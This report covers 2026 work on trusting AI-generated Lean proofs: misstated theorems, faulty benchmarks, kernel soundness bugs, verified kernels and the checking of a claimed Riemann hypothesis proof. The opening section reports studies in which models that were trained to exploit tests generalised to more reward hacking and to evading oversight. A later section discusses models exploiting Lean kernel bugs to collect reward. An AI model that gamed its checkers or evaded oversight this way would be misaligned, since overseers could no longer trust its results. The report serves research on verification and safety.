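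Other experiments suggest that the habit of exploiting tests spreads more readily than serious misbehaviour does. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both models carried the exploits over to tasks with a different structure and pursued reward more than before, but they did not become severely misaligned. The invented documents may have contributed to Anthropic's result, although the two studies also used different models.

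Training a model on exploits that cause minor harm can also make it more likely to use exploits that cause serious harm. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after fine-tuning on minor-harm exploits, a model's rate of successful exploits rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where they caused serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks that required evading oversight. All of these tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the model did not have to generalize far.

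Some exploits come from the examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning begins. This happened in experiments by Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues, who prevented it by keeping only the correct solutions instead of all that passed the faulty test.

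## Whether a checked proof proves the intended statement, 2026

Proof checkers such as Lean come closer to having no false positives than any other kind of checker. Unless Lean has a bug, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from its axioms. But a person or an AI system has to write the statement first, and Lean cannot check whether it means what its author intended. If it doesn't, the mistake is called a specification error. These errors matter more now because AI companies release formal proofs faster than mathematicians can read the statements.

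### How a misstated theorem can be false or far too easy

A formal statement is code that defines a mathematical claim, and a formal proof is separate code that derives the claim from the axioms. Lean checks every step of the proof, but it checks the statement only for grammar. For example, it rejects a statement that adds a number to a set.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how little this guarantees in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right at first glance:

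for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is missing the condition that a, b and c are positive.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is worse, because a proof then goes through. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture. The intended claim was that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. Instead of p + q = n, he in effect wrote

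(p + q) − n = 0

The two equations are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but not in Lean's natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The second equation therefore holds whenever p + q is no larger than n, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every n. If n is 20, for example, Lean calculates 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis proved the statement this way, and all six kernels he tried accepted the proof. He then checked 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 was the right sum only for 6. The kernels were correct to accept the proof because the statement is true, and running more of them could not have shown that it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

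The same thing has happened by accident. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that an AI system called Aristotle solved a Lean version of Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

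1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people would write it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Answering the first question takes a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics, while the others can mostly be settled by computer, though sometimes only by a very large one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

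Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. A file can use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. A program called Comparator guards against both. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies one file with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Because the statement is in a separate file, whoever writes the proof cannot change it unnoticed. Comparator still relies on the user to state the theorem correctly, and Karazoupis's false Goldbach passed it.

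The fourth question is about the checker itself, and using several independently written kernels helps to answer it.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files, and most of the problems it found came under the first. In *The Footprint Moved*, it reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site corrected those and listed 20 further mismatches for later. AI agents compared the pages with the files, so they may have missed others.

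### OpenAI's release of 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says they covered 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It says it is sharing Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and will add more.

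Buzzard says around 45% of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He counts 290 theorems with Lean code, perhaps because some papers share a theorem. For around 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

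OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the Lean versions were finished. Readers who see Lean code next to a paper may assume that Lean has checked its main result. For many of the other papers, nobody had worked through all four questions when Buzzard wrote in November, though he had no reason to expect those papers to fail.

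The first errors found were in papers without Lean code. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI had warned in its notes to the release that some of the unformalized results "could have issues", as quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers are weak evidence of the true error rate, because hardly anyone could have read the rest in a day.

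### Statements that depend on thousands of lines of definitions

Anyone who knows Lean can spot the mistake in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem, because the statement uses only whole numbers and powers. But many research-level statements use concepts missing from Mathlib, the Lean library whose definitions human experts have checked. Somebody has to define those concepts first, and an error in any definition can change what the theorem means.

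The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is an extreme case. It places each of these groups in one of several infinite families or among 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of code from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard reports that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. They include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which are still missing from Mathlib. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

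Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If one definition had mistakenly described some other group instead of a sporadic one, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and Lean would have rejected any proof. But a proof doesn't protect against definitions that are too broad. If one of the families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but trivial, just as 3 + 3 proved the misstated Goldbach conjecture. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

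A statement without a proof lacks even this support. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection has received a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

A Lean proof can establish the right theorem and still leave the accompanying paper unchecked. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". In a blow-up, a smooth flow develops a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in a finite time. The company published a written proof and a Lean proof, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

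Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this confidence should not extend to the written proof. They start with a simple example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

Researchers gave ChatGPT-6 a proof that factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 when the true value is 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, so the claim is true, but the proof the researchers supplied was still wrong.

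An AI system's Lean code can differ from the written proof because the system usually revises the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system has to find a different argument to pass. As a check on the written proof, Lean therefore has a specification error.

Bastounis and colleagues found two clear differences between the written proof and the Lean proof in the Navier–Stokes work. One is in an estimate of how smooth the solution of an auxiliary equation is. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so the written estimate is stronger than the one Lean checked. Both arguments break the functions into waves and add up their contributions. The contribution of a wave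 with frequency k shrinks like 1/k³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/k⁴ with five. The written estimate looks correct too, because in this two-dimensional problem the sum is finite for any power above 2.

The other difference is in a proof that two solutions must be identical. The written proof bounds a term involving pressure by one measure of the difference between the solutions' velocities. The Lean proof uses a different method, and its bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, so it does not establish the written bound.

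These examples show that the Lean proof differs from the written one, but they do not cast doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI described its code as formalizing the "results presented in" the paper, which is fair for the main theorem but not for every estimate in the proof. Mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas therefore still have to rely on people reading it.

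Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, because a program would have to resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text. This result concerns all possible texts and does not rule out checking a particular paper. They asked ChatGPT-6 to compare the two versions of each disputed passage, and it described the difference in just over three minutes. Confirming such differences by hand took them much longer.

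### Errors in formal benchmarks

Developers measure AI provers on large collections of Lean statements, so mistakes in the statements distort the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks, in 13 overlapping versions totaling 10,318 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about code that might not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so the software flagged divisions where nothing ruled out a zero denominator. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong.

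The table shows one version of each benchmark, to avoid counting the same problem twice.

| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench stands out mainly because 199 of its findings, half of all the proven defects, are uses of axioms or "sorry" placeholders. Lean lets later code cite a statement marked "sorry" as if it were proved, so a prover could use the statement without proving it. The totals therefore show that errors are common enough to matter, but not what share of statements is wrong.

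Some errors come from the original problem. ProverBench asks for a proof that every whole-number solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfies

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x

For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5. The left side of the original equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u. Swapping them back gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. The Lean version added a second mistake by leaving out the definition of u.

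Other statements have conditions that contradict each other. A CombiBench problem was about a repeating sequence whose shortest period is N. Its Lean version required that no number below N be a period but did not exclude 0, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0 places. No sequence could meet the conditions, so a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

The auditors also made at least one mistake. They list a ProofNet exercise in linear algebra as faulty because its Lean version omits the textbook's condition that a space is finite-dimensional, but the theorem is true without that condition.

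Errors in formal statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, but one solved 3 of the corrected versions and the other solved 2. In ProofNet, where some statements were too weak, corrections lowered the provers' scores. If a benchmark contains both kinds of error, they can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

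### Ways to test a statement

The easiest way to test a statement is to try it on cases with known answers. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture fails this test because it gives 3 and 3 as two primes that add up to 20.

Another test is to try to prove that the statement is false. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes AI provers that found 23 wrong entries in two benchmarks for verified software, CLEVER and VERINA. Aristotle found errors because it tries to disprove each claim as well as prove it, while Claude Code pointed them out in its written replies. The most common fault, found in nine entries, was wrong logic in the specification. After Claude Code corrected all 23 entries, the most successful prover proved 20.

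*Vero* (2026), another software benchmark, lets agents report errors in the benchmark by submitting such disproofs. An agent can prove that the benchmark's reference program breaks its specification, that no program could meet a requirement, or that several requirements contradict one another. For example, if the input contains repeats, a sorting program cannot both keep every item and return a list without repeats. Without this option, the benchmark would count an impossible task as the agent's failure.

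Failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence of an error. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts proved 78% of a sample of AI-written statements that AI provers had failed to prove. Most of the others lacked a condition that mathematicians usually take for granted, such as that a set is not empty.

Disproofs expose false statements but not weak ones. To find weak statements, someone has to compare the Lean version with the original, and AI models can help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems where people had already identified errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. With so many false alarms, it can help people decide which statements to read first but cannot replace their judgement.

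Careful human reviewers miss translation errors too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team took theorems from 50 papers in one of the field's leading journals, translated them into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, and checked each reported problem themselves. The models found real mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

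The team corrected these problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody had found another mistranslation by the time the team wrote about it. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems, which is good evidence that those 40 statements are at least not false. Larger collections need continual repair. By the same date, Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 corrections to misstated ones.

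## Whether the proof checker can be trusted, and the Riemann hypothesis, 2026

Even when the formal statement is right, a proof is only as reliable as the program that accepted it. In his Xena Project post, Buzzard says that some people treat a result as certain when told that Lean has checked the proof, while others think such a claim is worth very little because Lean has bugs and AI systems readily exploit checkers. Events in 2026 supported both views. AI tools helped find several bugs in the most important part of Lean, and an Anthropic mathematician and Claude used Lean to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

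### The kernel and soundness bugs

Most of Lean's code helps people write proofs by filling in missing steps and turning readable code into a fully explicit proof, called a proof term. None of that code has to be right, because the kernel, a much smaller program, checks every step of the finished proof term. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which a small trusted program can verify no matter who produced it. An AI system can therefore use any method to search for a proof.

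The arrangement fails if the kernel has a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof can make every other statement provable, including both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation. Suppose A and "not A" both have proofs. Then "A or B" is true for any statement B, because A is true. But A is also false, so B must be true. Programmers demonstrate a soundness bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can't be true.

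On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug of this kind that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean compiles the file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a metaprogram running alongside the kernel already had cruder ways to make Lean accept bad proofs, and the bug, unlike the next one, did not affect people who checked suspect proofs with Comparator.

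### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with the help of AI.

Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited a different bug in each kernel.

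The bug in Lean's kernel concerned nested types, such as a tree defined as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel handles such a definition by building an auxiliary type. If the definition took an input that it never used, the auxiliary type omitted that input and the kernel did not check it. Kumar's proof supplied a malformed expression for such an input. Nanoda did check the input, but an unrelated bug let this expression through. Bailey's project had fixed that bug only a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

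On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected version the same day and advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

An independent kernel protects better against accidental errors than against a proof designed to exploit bugs in both kernels. A third kernel, lean4lean, was not fully independent of the official one and had the same bug, because its code for these types was translated from the official code.

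Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found more bugs in the kernel using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, and the developers made six changes in response. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, classifies three of the six faults as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. Only one could get a false proof past Comparator when Comparator ran Lean's kernel alone. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all six.

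Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle constructs recursive types and functions from a few basic axioms. This is laborious but happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds such types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson also doubted the value of independent kernels because he knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed.

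Nanoda's record on the OpenAI bugs, published two days after Paulson's post, is a partial answer to the second point. It shows that an independent kernel can reject what the official one accepts, though people had found these bugs by looking for them, and no one had been relying on a false proof. De Moura replies only indirectly to the first point, that a bigger kernel has more room for implementation bugs. He correctly says that the Collatz case was such a bug and not a hole in Lean's logic, but this doesn't answer the objection. Paulson grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

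De Moura also rejects a proposal to restrict metaprograms, because an attacker could still write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs on its own, in a separate process.

### Whether AI agents will look for kernel bugs

A soundness bug would be an especially bad flaw in a checker used for training, because a proof of False can be turned into a proof of any statement. A model that found such a bug during training could get full reward on every problem without doing any mathematics.

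*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, gives the terms of a $256 bet between Max and Thomas, who both work with formal proofs. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and is found to be flawed only after at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement.

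They agree that some AI system will probably cheat. Max expects it because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that exploit their checkers, and Lean is an obvious checker to train on. Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib, expects the community to notice in time. A hidden exploit tends to break when someone examines it in an unexpected way. For example, if a programmer writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Anyone who reviewed that proof could tell it was a cheat. Kumar had used it to publicise his company, which relies on a different checker. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

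Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the organisation that develops it, considers the danger theoretical so far. In *Riemann con leche* (3 December 2026), he writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He has seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

Breitner is well placed to hear about public cases, but much of the relevant behaviour would occur in private training runs. Max points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI found all its kernel bugs by looking for them or discovered some when a model exploited them in training. A model can also exploit a bug without setting out to cheat. In May 2025, Lean users discussed a bug that had appeared in proofs by a DeepSeek model, and Rute (2025) suggested that the model may have treated the faulty step as legitimate reasoning.

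### A kernel with a proof of its own

Lean's developers first responded with more kernels. A public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, now has 36 checkers. The developers also ran them on an export, a plain file that lists a project's definitions and proof terms. A Lean source file can run almost any program as it compiles, and can change what the word "theorem" does. The export contains nothing to run, so a kernel can read it without being exposed to the contents of the source files.

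Adding kernels makes it harder for a false proof to pass all of them, but does not show that any one is correct. Breitner wanted a kernel mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. On 30 July he asked Claude to help with a more modest version, a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. The work also produced a tool that builds Lean's complicated types from five basic ones and proves that the results obey the right rules, which is close to what Paulson recommends.

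Breitner's next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that covers every step it could take, so it doesn't have to justify each one as it runs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. De Moura describes them in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (15 October 2026). The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each Lean type corresponds to a set, and anything of that type, including a proof of a statement, corresponds to a member of the set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

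This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The set theory used for the model is itself consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- Lean's official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. There is some circularity here, since con-leche exists because people had doubts about the official kernel. But the known kernel bugs could be reached only through metaprograms that sent it unusual definitions, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to have benefited from one by accident.
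- The compiler that turned con-leche into a working program, and the software that runs it, did not introduce an error.

To reduce dependence on Lean's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the language Rust, then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler could affect con-leche, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault.

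Even with the guarantee, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

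Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the zeta function to almost all complex numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or modules, and there was no readable paper. Thomas had feared that an exploit could hide in just this kind of enormous proof.

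The statement was easy to check by comparison. It was already part of Mathlib, and in ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The excluded even numbers are zeros that Riemann already knew about. The condition s ≠ 1 is included because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there, just as it assigns a value to 2/0.

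*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this statement. The paper was finished about 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Because the theory's definitions support a major known theorem, they are unlikely to be badly wrong.

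Alpöge's code also proved four other theorems, including the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two short files contain the whole claim, and the rest of the code serves to prove it.

The checks each rule out a different failure, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished most of them on the day of the announcement. His page *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records them with their times. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

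| Check | Result | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review Mathlib's statement | Correct | The theorem means something else |
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing or broken code |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical | Someone has altered the definitions |
| List the axioms used | Only the three standard ones | A gap, or an axiom that assumes the result |
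| Compare the theorem with a separate copy of the statement | Two tools found a match | The code proves a different theorem |
| Run kernels by different programmers | All accepted the proof | The proof exploits a bug in one kernel |
| Run kernels on an inert export | Accepted | Code in the source files interferes with the check |
| Run con-leche | Accepted | An error in the checking algorithm or a flaw in Lean's logic |
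| Run con-ron | Accepted | A fault in Lean's compiler |

The list of axioms matters because a bug outside the kernel can also yield a false proof. Marc Ilunga of the security company Trail of Bits found one while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Ilunga (2026) explains in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* that the bug involved extracting a piece of text from an extremely distant position. By Lean's definition the result is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof looked valid in the editor, but its list of axioms included an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiled code. Alpöge's proof has no such axiom.

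To compare the statements, community members wrote a file that contained the theorems without proofs and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool built into con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the theorems in this file.

The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after a little over three minutes on 64. Some checks did not go through the first time, though in these cases no kernel rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean returned no result because they did not support one type that the proof uses, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules, which passed when he raised the limit.

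Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and so did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who confirmed all five theorems on 21 November. Claude had also written the proof and con-leche, so one family of models was involved at every stage. But the verdicts came from ordinary programs that anyone can run, and dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. People had written nanoda and the official kernel before the proof existed. The theorem could be false only if a hidden exploit worked against all these kernels, including one with a proof that no such exploit exists.

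On 25 November Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 794 modules compiled and that six kernels accepted the result after five hours. His computers did not allow the usual sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, but Sutherland used one and got the same result. The shorter proof leaves far less room to hide an exploit, and people could conceivably read all of it.

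### How the proof was found and what people understand of it

Most of what is known about the discovery comes from Alpöge. He started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which resemble the whole numbers in many ways but are easier to work with. Stepanov's method uses functions that equal zero many times at the same point. Testing for such repeated zeros normally involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

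Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he looked for a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed a way to imitate the repeated zeros. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining together about √X theta lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Claude's timeline of the work begins on 6 October, and Alpöge had the result by the Sunday before the announcement. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

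This is one participant's account, like Lenat's 60/40 division of credit with EURISKO, but it suggests that expert guidance mattered. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who draws a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

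The outline of the proof is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into a difficult estimate and two better-understood steps. The estimate concerns the difference between a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to y and the sum's expected value. Apart from constant factors, a zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make this difference swing up and down by about y^0.6. At y = 10²⁰, that is 100 times as large as y^0.5, the size the hypothesis permits.

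The proof gives an upper bound on suitable combinations of these differences. The bound grows only slightly faster than y^0.5 and holds from Y to Y^1.5 for arbitrarily large Y. A zero to the right of 1/2 would eventually make the difference exceed the bound, so there are none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line at 1/2, so there are none to the left either. Two kernels have separately checked the argument from the bound to the hypothesis. The hard part is proving the bound, which takes the long chains of theta lifts and a great deal of modern number theory.

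Nobody has yet written that part out for human readers. Alpöge produced a version of more than 250,000 pages but decided it was too unreadable to publish, and he admits he has little mastery of some of the theory involved. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. The theorem is not in doubt, since the Lean code proves everything it needs, but the parts of the argument covered by these hypotheses still have no classical account.

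Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempts a different proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo wrote it for people to read, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks extracting the ideas from Alpöge and Claude's proof will take years. But Alpöge suspects he made some poor choices in the argument and expects much shorter proofs fairly soon.
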